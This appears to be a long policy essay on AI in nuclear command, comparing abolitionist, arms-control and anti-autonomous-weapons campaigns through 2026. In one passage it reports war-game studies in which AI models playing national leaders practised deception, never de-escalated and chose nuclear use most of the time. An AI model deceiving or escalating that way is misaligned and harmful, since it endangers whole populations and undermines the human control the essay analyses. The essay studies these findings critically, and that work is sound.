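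IPPNW makes a second demand that has little to do with command and control. It says nuclear power, including small modular reactors, is not the way to meet AI's energy needs. It also puts more weight than ICAN does on the prospect of "self-taught machines" making a snap decision to launch. And it says that on several occasions someone had ordered a nuclear strike, or protocol called for one. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 do not support a claim that strong, since none of them reached a conference with the president.

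In May 2026 the campaigners gained a useful phrase and perhaps a powerful ally. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) introduced his letter to the Church on AI by saying that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed". He said he chose the strong word deliberately. He explained that the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament, and that in a similar sense people must now free AI from the thinking that makes it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death".

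In the address, Pope Leo compared AI with nuclear technology but did not discuss AI in nuclear command. He had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons that people could hardly govern, and of algorithms that shut people out of healthcare and jobs. He wants AI to serve the common good, "like nuclear energy", so disarming it means governing it well, whereas disarming nuclear weapons means getting rid of them. Abolitionists can fairly quote him in support of both causes, but the claim that AI strengthens the case against nuclear weapons comes from them, not from him.

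According to IPPNW, the encyclical inspired the July 2026 assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports more than 200 participants, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The assembly produced the Rome Declaration, which belongs mainly to the campaign for limits on AI.

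Parke gave an interview there to Vatican News, which the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales carried on its website under the title *Nuclear weapons and AI demand a new way of thinking*. Her emphasis was more moral than in 2023. She called nuclear disarmament and the governance of AI "a moral frontier" comparable to the abolition of slavery. Asked what leaders could do within a year to make the world safer, she answered that they should join the TPNW, which she said had around 100 signatories.

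She also said that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had shown nuclear weapons to be "strategically irrelevant". That seems too strong. The weapons did not prevent either war, but Russia's nuclear threats may well have affected how much help other countries were willing to give Ukraine. Her claim also fits badly with the argument her own organisation published that week, that nuclear weapons are a problem because so much depends on the fear they cause.

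### The argument from fear

ICAN's *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026) appeared on 14 July, two days before the anniversary of the first nuclear test. ICAN begins by setting aside the popular fear of a machine that launches the missiles, saying that no government or strategist currently advocates it. (This is nearly true, Lowther and McGiffin being the best-known exceptions.) Its subject is the software that helps to detect launches, analyse sensor data and model escalation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

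1. Deterrence is a form of communication. One side displays what it could do so that people on the other side will be afraid and hold back.
2. It can therefore work only on a mind that is capable of fear.
3. Software has no such mind. An enemy can deceive it or feed it false data, but cannot frighten it into restraint.
4. Leaders increasingly depend on software for what they see, in what order they see it, and how fast they think they must respond.
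5. So AI weakens the psychological basis of deterrence, and it also encourages overconfidence and haste.
6. That basis was never sound. Luck prevented nuclear war, along with individuals who defied protocol.

ICAN concludes that governments should eliminate nuclear weapons rather than try to make deterrence "AI-proof", because the risks are part of the system and would remain without AI.

The first two steps are close to what many scholars of deterrence believe. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) describes the standard realist view that the threat of mutual destruction makes rational actors cautious. Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist who supports prohibition, described deterrence to a peace conference in New York as a fragile relationship that depends on threats and human psychology (*Power politics and democracy in the nuclear age*, 2026).

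But caution differs from fear. A program feels nothing, but it might still recommend restraint if its designers set a high enough penalty for nuclear war. The third step is true as a claim about feelings, but it doesn't establish how the software would behave.

The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, describes simulated crises in which three AI models each played a national leader, with intelligence reports, a chain of command and a range of options. The models practised deception and reasoned skilfully about their opponents' psychology. Under acute pressure, none of them chose to accommodate the other side, withdraw or de-escalate. This appears to be the King's College London study in which, according to AI Frontiers, the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time.

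These results support ICAN's case better than its remark that code "has no psyche" does. They are weaker evidence about the systems now under development, because the models were playing the president, a job almost nobody wants to give them. But a program that never recommends backing down would also be a bad adviser.

Only the sixth step leads to abolition. Someone who accepted just the first five could reasonably conclude that states should remove the AI and keep the missiles. To argue for abolition, ICAN must also show that deterrence was already failing, and its evidence is the history of close calls. That history is less one-sided than ICAN suggests. Luck may have played a large part, but so did separate sensors and the officers who compared their readings. The record shows that the system was dangerous, but deterrence may still have helped prevent war.

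### Who has to be afraid

A defender of deterrence can accept everything ICAN says about algorithms and deny that it matters, because human leaders make the decision and they still fear nuclear war. A president who receives radar data processed by a machine-learning program knows as well as any earlier president that a nuclear war would destroy American cities. If deterrence needs only leaders who fear that outcome, AI has not undermined it.

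ICAN's fourth step contains the reply that what leaders fear depends on what they believe is happening. Suppose a government moves its mobile missiles out of their bases during a crisis to show that it is serious. An experienced diplomat might see this as a warning and advise caution. A program trained mostly on exercises might report preparations for an attack and attach a probability to them. A president who read that report would fear an imminent strike and might decide to fire first.

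The worry about AI shaping what commanders believe makes a more persuasive argument for abolition than the claim that nobody can intimidate an algorithm, but it is less specific to abolitionists. The retired general Jack Shanahan shares this worry and does not conclude that the United States should disarm.

Automation could also strengthen a nuclear threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about a war in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some, chosen at random, read that Russian leaders controlled the weapons in the normal way. Others read that an automated system would launch if its sensors detected NATO forces coming to help Estonia.

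A threat to start a nuclear war is usually hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to reconsider. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch when the system was automated. The parliamentarians were nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians were less certain of their estimates, and that this uncertainty made them more careful.

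The effects are modest, and respondents only had to accept that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of that without showing them the code. But the experiment exposes a gap in ICAN's reasoning. Deterrence requires one side to fear the other, and a machine can cause that fear even though it cannot feel fear itself.

This need not trouble abolitionists. The invader in the scenario uses the automated threat to keep others from rescuing its victim, which is not an argument for keeping nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating launch because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias, and they favour a binding agreement against it. Unlike ICAN, they also recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen the forces they would use to retaliate.

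### The years before abolition

The harder objection for abolitionists is that states may not give up nuclear weapons while they still value them. Heather Williams, who directs the nuclear programme at the think tank CSIS, writes that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but "have almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". States now rely more on nuclear weapons. In *Disarmament by Replacement* (2026), Williams suggests that if the weapons do go, it may be because a newer technology does their job better. She writes that this might happen sooner than most people think, though the result may not be the world that disarmament advocates have in mind.

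Armed forces are deciding now what software to buy, and a treaty that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined does not restrict those purchases. A disarmament conference in 2050 would come too late to help a president who faced a false alarm in 2028.

ICAN does support some interim measures. It calls human control over launches important, asks governments to disclose how they use AI in nuclear systems, and wants UN discussions to continue. IPPNW's demand to keep AI out also applies until abolition. So the dispute is mostly about how much to expect from such measures and which of them do harm.

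The disagreement is sharpest over modernisation, which Parke wants to end. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its missiles in the first hour has a reason to speed up its response, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. If Horowitz is right, ending modernisation while keeping the weapons could increase the pressure to automate. ICAN responds that AI is "not a reason to modernise" and that security should depend less on nuclear weapons altogether. That aim is coherent, but it does not address a state that keeps its weapons and feels less secure about them.

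Others have argued that abolition would be dangerous. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Kallenborn called the TPNW a threat to humanity, arguing that nuclear weapons restrain world wars, which frees nations to cooperate against other dangers. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2024) reposted a reply that called this "deeply misguided". The group also quotes Parke's answer to such arguments: "Nuclear deterrence may well work until the day it doesn't."

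Simple arithmetic supports her answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is one per cent a year. The chance of a war within seventy years is then about 50 per cent. If perfect rules for AI cut the yearly chance in half, the seventy-year chance would still be about 30 per cent. People would not accept such odds for a reactor or an airliner, which is why abolitionists think making the weapons safer is not enough.

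The same arithmetic is also a reason not to neglect the rules. If abolition took forty years, halving the yearly chance would lower the risk over that period from about 33 per cent to about 18, which the promise of abolition alone would not do. Abolitionists would also have to show that a world without nuclear weapons would stay that way, since a state that secretly rebuilt a few would face no retaliation in kind.

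Mian thinks the abolitionists have already won much of the argument, because most countries now support prohibition. But he thinks they lack a way to turn that majority into power over the nine governments that have the weapons.

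## The case for binding limits on AI in nuclear command

As Mian describes, nine governments have nuclear weapons, none is about to give them up, and several are already bringing AI into their armed forces. Arms control campaigners therefore want rules on what AI may do in nuclear systems for as long as the weapons exist. Most also hope for disarmament, but they want the rules without waiting for it.

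Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, gave the fullest statement of this position to the Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo on 14 July 2026. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), he called the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". He wanted national laws and international agreements because governments can change their policies and executive orders at will, and because he did not think anyone could count on the companies that profit from AI.

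Kimball has criticized deterrence as "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable". He differs from ICAN mainly in how much he expects from limits that stop short of abolition.

### The risks

Some of the eight risks Kimball lists come from AI that works badly. Language models can produce false analysis, an enemy can corrupt the data a program relies on, and new software gives hackers more ways into a system. Kimball also warned of unprogrammed "emergent" behaviour, which arises when simple parts interact.

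Other risks would remain even if the software worked well. Faster processing speeds up operations, leaving people less time to oversee decisions and the plans behind them. After an attack, officers might give the president a list of responses that an algorithm had just devised, and the president, under stress, might trust it too readily. AI that can find another state's submarines and mobile missiles might also lead that state to strike first in a crisis or build more weapons.

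Kimball's remaining worry is shared equipment. In 2024 General Cotton said AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". If conventional and nuclear forces use the same networks, a cyberattack on conventional operations could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Kimball added that badly configured conventional software might cause an accidental nuclear launch. He did not explain how, and it is hard to see how this could happen while crews still need an authenticated order.

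As evidence that the changes are under way, Kimball quoted Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Correll was talking about analyzing large streams of data, not about launching nuclear weapons.

No single rule would deal with all of these risks. For example, keeping AI out of American nuclear command would not stop the United States from using AI to search for Chinese missiles.

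### What each limit would change

Kimball wants AI that assists with early warning to have no physical connection to launch systems. It could display its assessment on a screen but could not send anything to the missiles. As far as anyone outside government knows, the American system already works this way, so the rule would mainly prevent a future change. It might matter more for Russia's Perimeter, where the same system checks for signs of an attack and transmits the launch orders.

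Physically separating AI from nuclear command systems would not stop people from believing a false report. In June 1980, a duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft after reading a false warning on a screen. It may also be hard to establish which systems are connected. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors.

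Kimball would also forbid the use of AI to choose targets, both in the war plans that officers write in advance and in any "adaptive" retargeting once nuclear weapons have been used. This ban would constrain Strategic Command more, because it would rule out AI for much of the crisis planning that advocates hope to speed up. It would also have to define "choosing". If a computer vision program finds a mobile launcher in a satellite image and an officer adds it to the target list, the officer has chosen the target, but from among the objects that the program detected.

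Kimball's broadest technical proposal is for firebreaks, which are technical or procedural barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. For example, a program that plans conventional air strikes might propose destroying a radar that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. A firebreak could freeze the plan until a senior officer had reviewed it. Someone would first have to tell the program which sites have a nuclear role, and governments usually keep that secret.

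Kimball's association is still working out the details of firebreaks with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and security specialists. They plan to draw up a menu of options, test them in tabletop exercises for the American case, and then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes recommendations so far as "tentative and scattershot". Kimball was therefore asking governments to commit to barriers that his own colleagues were still designing. By September his proposal was more modest. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggested that the nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on firebreaks, and that Presidents Trump and Xi open discussions on AI in nuclear systems at their summit that month.

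Governments would also report regularly to a standing expert group on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems and on their safeguards. UN resolution 80/23, on which Kimball built this idea, only urges them to publish national policies. Regular meetings could at least expose differences in what governments mean. In 2026 Russia reported that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, while the United States promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. An expert could ask each government what its statement implies for a program that sorts radar tracks. But governments would write their own reports and could leave out embarrassing information.

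Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This proposal would probably change more than any other, though it doesn't involve software. For the United States, it would mean giving up launch on warning for its land-based missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, estimates that the present policy may leave less than 20 minutes to decide. A president who could wait for proof of an attack would need fast advice from a machine much less, and a false alarm would be less dangerous whether AI or a 46-cent chip had caused it.

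This remedy is in tension with one of the risks Kimball identifies, because a government that fears losing its missiles to an AI-guided attack has more reason to launch them early. The United States could fall back on its submarines, but Pakistan has no comparable force. Kimball also wants governments to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Governments would then have to stop threatening to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion, the threat that weaker states may value most.

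Kimball would let AI assist with warning as long as it stayed disconnected, so his limits are looser than the "permanent firewall" that the doctors' federation IPPNW wants. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also sees possible benefits in using AI for warning, despite the lack of real nuclear conflicts to train a program on.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government could adopt rules like these and still not know whether its own systems complied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks this is a danger because advanced AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many people who run nuclear forces don't understand advanced AI. It wants every nuclear-armed state to look for weaknesses in its systems through an independent fail-safe review.

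The United States recently completed such a review. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the group worked with Congress to require an independent review in the 2022 defence act. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. The group has since held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. The list does not include Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

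An AI-informed review would have to cover more than nuclear command. Software for intelligence analysis, cyber operations or conventional targeting can affect how leaders interpret a warning, even if it belongs to a different part of the armed forces. Reviewers could no longer assume, for example, that engineers can adequately test a technology before anyone depends on it. They could examine an older system's fixed design and return some years later, but a machine-learning program may change with every update, so a review could be out of date within months.

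Such reviews do not bind a government, which can do nothing about an alarming report, and outsiders may never learn what the report said. But a review could supply the facts needed to set a sensible limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* similarly argues for assessing how AI might cause failures to spread through the more than 200 parts of the American system. Even General Cotton, who wanted more AI in that system, called for research to map its "cascading risks".

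### The bill in Congress

In 2023, some American legislators tried to turn the least disputed of these limits into law. Democratic Senator Ed Markey and three House members, Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck, introduced a bill to bar autonomous AI from launching nuclear weapons. Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders joined Markey in the Senate. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human in the loop, so in a press release published by the Framingham Source, a Massachusetts news site, the sponsors presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy".

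The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that was not under meaningful human control. The bill defined such control as human control over the choice and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use.

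The definition requires less than most campaigners want, since the person doesn't have to understand the system or have time to judge. The bill also covered only autonomous weapons, so a program that recommended a target to an officer would have counted as decision support and probably stayed legal.

The sponsors had a point about changes in policy. In their findings, they quoted a sentence on human control over nuclear decisions from the State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI. According to Kimball, the current version omits that sentence.

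The bill never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2023) counted 25 House co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, but recorded no House action after the bill was introduced. Lieu also tried to attach a shorter version to the annual defence bill. His June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), kept the definition of meaningful human control. The revision he offered to the House in July dropped the definition, which would have left the Pentagon to decide what "meaningful" required.

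In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using autonomous systems or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The ban is firmer than the policy statement in the defence act for 2025. But the committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill eight days earlier. The senators were willing to ban a use of AI that the armed forces had already promised to avoid, but not one that the forces might want. On 8 December the committee released the text that the two chambers had negotiated (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The launch ban can become law through that bill only if the negotiators kept it.

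### From Chicago to Rome

In July 2025, a group of Nobel laureates held an assembly at the University of Chicago on preventing nuclear war, with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the university's Existential Risk Laboratory and Pugwash. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended, according to the editor's note to the Bulletin's *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). UChicago News (2025) counted 13 laureates and 40 experts in the group that issued the appeal, so some attendees may not have signed.

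One paragraph of the Chicago declaration covers AI, and others cover nuclear testing, missile defence and weapons in space. The signatories asked for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command, and for more time to check information before deciding whether to use force. They acknowledged that both AI and people are fallible, and asked that at least two people take part in any decision about using nuclear weapons. In the United States, where the president alone can give the order, the two-person requirement would be a bigger change than anything they requested on AI. UChicago News reports that the assembly also favoured AI-assisted monitoring for nuclear tests, though the declaration does not mention it.

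A year later, the Castel Gandolfo meeting added AI to its title. Pugwash was again an organising partner. The more than 200 participants included laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, specialists from over 30 institutions, and leaders of several faiths. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on the same panel as Kimball. The number of laureates who signed the text seems to have stayed about the same, since *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen did so in Rome on 16 July. The main change was that staff of AI companies joined the laureates and nuclear experts, who had made up most of the Chicago meeting.

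The tone had also changed. The Chicago signatories did "not deny that the fear of nuclear war has played a role" in keeping some stability, a position that a supporter of deterrence could accept. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration, rejects "the belief that lasting security can be built on fear".

### Reading the Rome Declaration

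The Rome Declaration states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This is its least controversial sentence, and most generals would agree with it. The next sentence calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to maintain meaningful human control.

Arms control groups can read this sentence as a call for a binding agreement. IPPNW can support it because it sees all AI integration as reckless, while an officer who wants to use AI for early warning can support it on the view that careful integration isn't reckless. These readings are all possible because the declaration doesn't define "reckless," list any forbidden uses or name anyone to judge what counts as reckless.

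In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. That definition doesn't help much, because a government that had never understood the risk would not be reckless, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's main complaint is that governments don't understand it.

The second half of the sentence would be a more useful test, making integration reckless whenever it undermines meaningful human control. But the participants had trouble with that term too. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that they returned repeatedly to how to understand and define it. The treaty's scope is also uncertain, because the sentence mentions command, control and launch systems but not early warning or intelligence, where AI is most likely to influence a president.

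The Nuclear Threat Initiative got a narrower form of its fail-safe reviews into the declaration. The participants want the reviews to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". This wording describes AI as an outside attacker, but the Initiative is at least as worried about software that the armed forces install themselves.

For people who worry about advanced AI in general, the participants asked governments and companies to "enable" a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" (development of the most capable systems) by setting up verification and evaluations. They did not ask them to begin a slowdown. They would also forbid fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, unless people can monitor and halt it. Staff of AI companies could probably accept this. Two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association,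 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research.

The declaration offers abolitionists a call for negotiations toward eliminating nuclear weapons "within an agreed and time-bound framework", but it sets no date, so governments would first have to agree on the timetable. The participants also praised the norms in the TPNW, which the Chicago signatories had not mentioned, but did not ask states to join the treaty, which is what ICAN most wants. They then called for lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning, which are all arms control measures. They even asked nuclear-armed states to "strengthen strategic stability". Specialists usually use this phrase for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, so it fits oddly in a text that rejects security through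 fear.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons gained the least from the declaration. The assembly discussed these weapons, and Kimball demanded binding rules on them in his speech, but the declaration does not mention the weapons.

These groups probably could not have agreed on a more precise text, and their agreement may justify the vagueness. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules. But the next drafters will have to define "reckless", and some current supporters will probably dislike the definition.

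### Could anyone check?

A missile treaty can rely on satellites to check compliance because silos are visible from space, but satellites can't show what software a command post runs. Two command posts can look identical and run different programs, and a government could reinstall a forbidden program an hour after inspectors left. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreigners examine its command system anyway, because what they learned could help an enemy disable it.

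The Nuclear Threat Initiative avoids the problem by proposing that each government review its own systems, with no need for an agreement or for rivals to do the same. Each government has a selfish reason to be thorough, because an accidental launch would probably bring retaliation on its own cities. Cheating is therefore less attractive than under a limit on warheads, where a secret stockpile might bring an advantage. The argument works best for obvious dangers like an automated launch. It is weaker for AI that helps commanders decide faster, because a government may see speed as an advantage and suspect that its rivals are keeping it.

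Kimball's September editorial proposes independent audits in addition to the regular reports. Auditors with security clearances from their own government could inspect the software without exposing it to an enemy. The enemy would have to trust auditors it had not chosen, but it might still learn something from how specific their findings were.

A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, would regulate the result instead of the software. States would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, much as regulators of civil nuclear power set safety targets and judge how well a plant performs. Nobody would need to decide whether a program counted as AI, and old rule-based software would have to meet the same standard. This approach also suits a technology whose risks the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes as "uncertain, dynamic, and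 more broadly distributed" than those of nuclear weapons.

The probability of an accidental launch is hard to measure. If the limit were one accidental launch in 10,000 years, showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system met it would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Reactor engineers get around this by using records of many pumps and valves to estimate how often each one fails, then combining the estimates. Nobody has comparable records for estimating how often a president would respond to a false alarm by ordering a launch.

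Other states could check the older parts of Kimball's programme more easily. He wants the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT to freeze their launchers for long-range nuclear weapons at current numbers. By his count, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. States could monitor such a freeze by satellite, without entering a command post. This would not show what software any of the five used, but Kimball hopes the freeze would improve relations enough for them to start talking about that software.

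## The case for refusing autonomous weapons and the work of building them

Campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, and some engineers and companies have refused to help build them. Both groups work mostly outside the nuclear field, and they don't always object for the same reasons.

### What the campaigners object to

Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, helped found it. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, holds that a machine should never decide who dies.

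Campaigners against autonomous weapons call the underlying problem "digital dehumanisation". A drone that picks its own targets classifies people by heat, shape and movement, and it may mistake a man carrying a pipe for one carrying a rifle. Better sensors might prevent that mistake, but the campaigners would still object to a machine killing someone without a human deciding that he should die. A soldier looking at the same man might notice that he was frightened or trying to surrender, and could choose not to shoot. This objection doesn't weaken as computers improve, and it is close to the moral argument that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility mostly set aside in the 1980s.

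A sceptic could answer that plenty of ordinary weapons kill people whom nobody chose individually. A gunner who shells a trench never sees who is in it. But the gunner chose the trench and the moment, and a court could ask why. An officer who launches a drone to search a district for six hours and attack whatever matches its target profile may not know whom it will attack, where or when. This is a good reply to the sceptic, though it shifts the argument from the victim's dignity to the attacker's control and responsibility. Landmines are a closer comparison than shells because they explode under whoever steps on them, and most governments have banned them.

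Advocates of a ban raise legal objections too. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, they doubt that a weapon without human control can tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. They also ask who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing if no person had chosen the target.

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty of "prohibitions and regulations". It would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons designed to target people. It would regulate other autonomous weapons, which could include a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The treaty would not clearly cover decision support, such as the target-selection software that the United States used in the 2026 war against Iran.

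The campaign against autonomous weapons shares people and methods with earlier ones. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had already worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, later founded Lex International, which promotes international law and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) treats meetings on autonomous weapons and cluster munitions as the work of a single community. Its members use the same humanitarian approach that produced the TPNW, and they try to write the treaty without the major military powers if those powers object.

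### The votes in New York

Campaigners first won a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports a committee vote of 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Assembly has voted on the issue every year since. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its 2025 resolution, passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots announced the latest result in October 2026, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

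These majorities are very large, but they have hardly changed, and they overstate support for a treaty. The resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by voting for one. The United States has resisted binding rules for years, yet it was not on Human Rights Watch's (2024) full list of states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained. A better measure is the campaign's count of states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That count was 98 in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

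### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States met in Geneva that month for the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which they had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. On 5 September, an expert group had finished three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down", although a record number of states now supported negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to start negotiating a legally binding protocol. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

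Løvold (2026) followed the drafts through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. But by Thursday evening opponents had put every operative part of the text in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

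On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument, presumed to be a protocol, with both binding and non-binding provisions, and then an instrument with no such presumption. At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The conference closed shortly before five on Saturday 21 November, having agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

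The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. It will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The CCW's consensus rule gives each of its 128 parties a veto, which also affects how they bargain. A state content with the present law loses nothing if a conference fails, while the states that want new law lose another year or more. So the majority had a reason to make concessions every few hours, and Russia had little reason to make any. The majority could have changed this by credibly threatening to leave and write a treaty elsewhere, but by accepting the final text they kept the talks in the CCW. They also accepted the same rule for the next two years, since the instrument must be elaborated "by consensus".

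### Who blocked more

Russia seems to have done most of the visible blocking. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans wanted a text that everyone could accept. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to any negotiations. In May 2023, a Russian diplomat had already told a UN debate that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

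But by the time Russia rejected the text at two in the morning, it was no longer a mandate for a treaty. The majority had already given up on making it binding, hoping to win over both the United States and Russia. It is fair to blame Russia for the loss of the word "negotiate", and both countries for the loss of the treaty mandate. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by Lex International, has a stake in this reading, but the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that activists accused both countries. The United States favoured voluntary norms and, according to Docherty, proposed taking five years to settle a mandate.

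Other governments may have been glad to let Russia object. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also says that European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran expressed support for a protocol or were at least willing to consider one. These statements are hard to reconcile for Britain, France and Germany, unless they were willing to discuss a protocol they did not want to be bound by. China, Iran and Ukraine all abstained on the 2024 resolution, so even a willingness to consider a protocol would be progress for them.

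### What activists made of it

Fihn called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", and that delay put civilians at risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

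The officials have a small point, because the experts' job is now to write the instrument itself. Their previous mandate, quoted in Stop Killer Robots (2026), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". That is slow progress after twelve years of talks, and the governments that stopped a treaty this time can do so again in 2028.

The previous review conference, in 2021, also failed to agree on negotiations, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority that included Russia and the United States of holding the majority hostage. Amnesty International UK reported then that campaigners thought they might need a separate process. The conventions on landmines and cluster munitions both came about this way, after governments lost patience with the CCW. Docherty says that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, about as long as the cluster munitions convention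 took.

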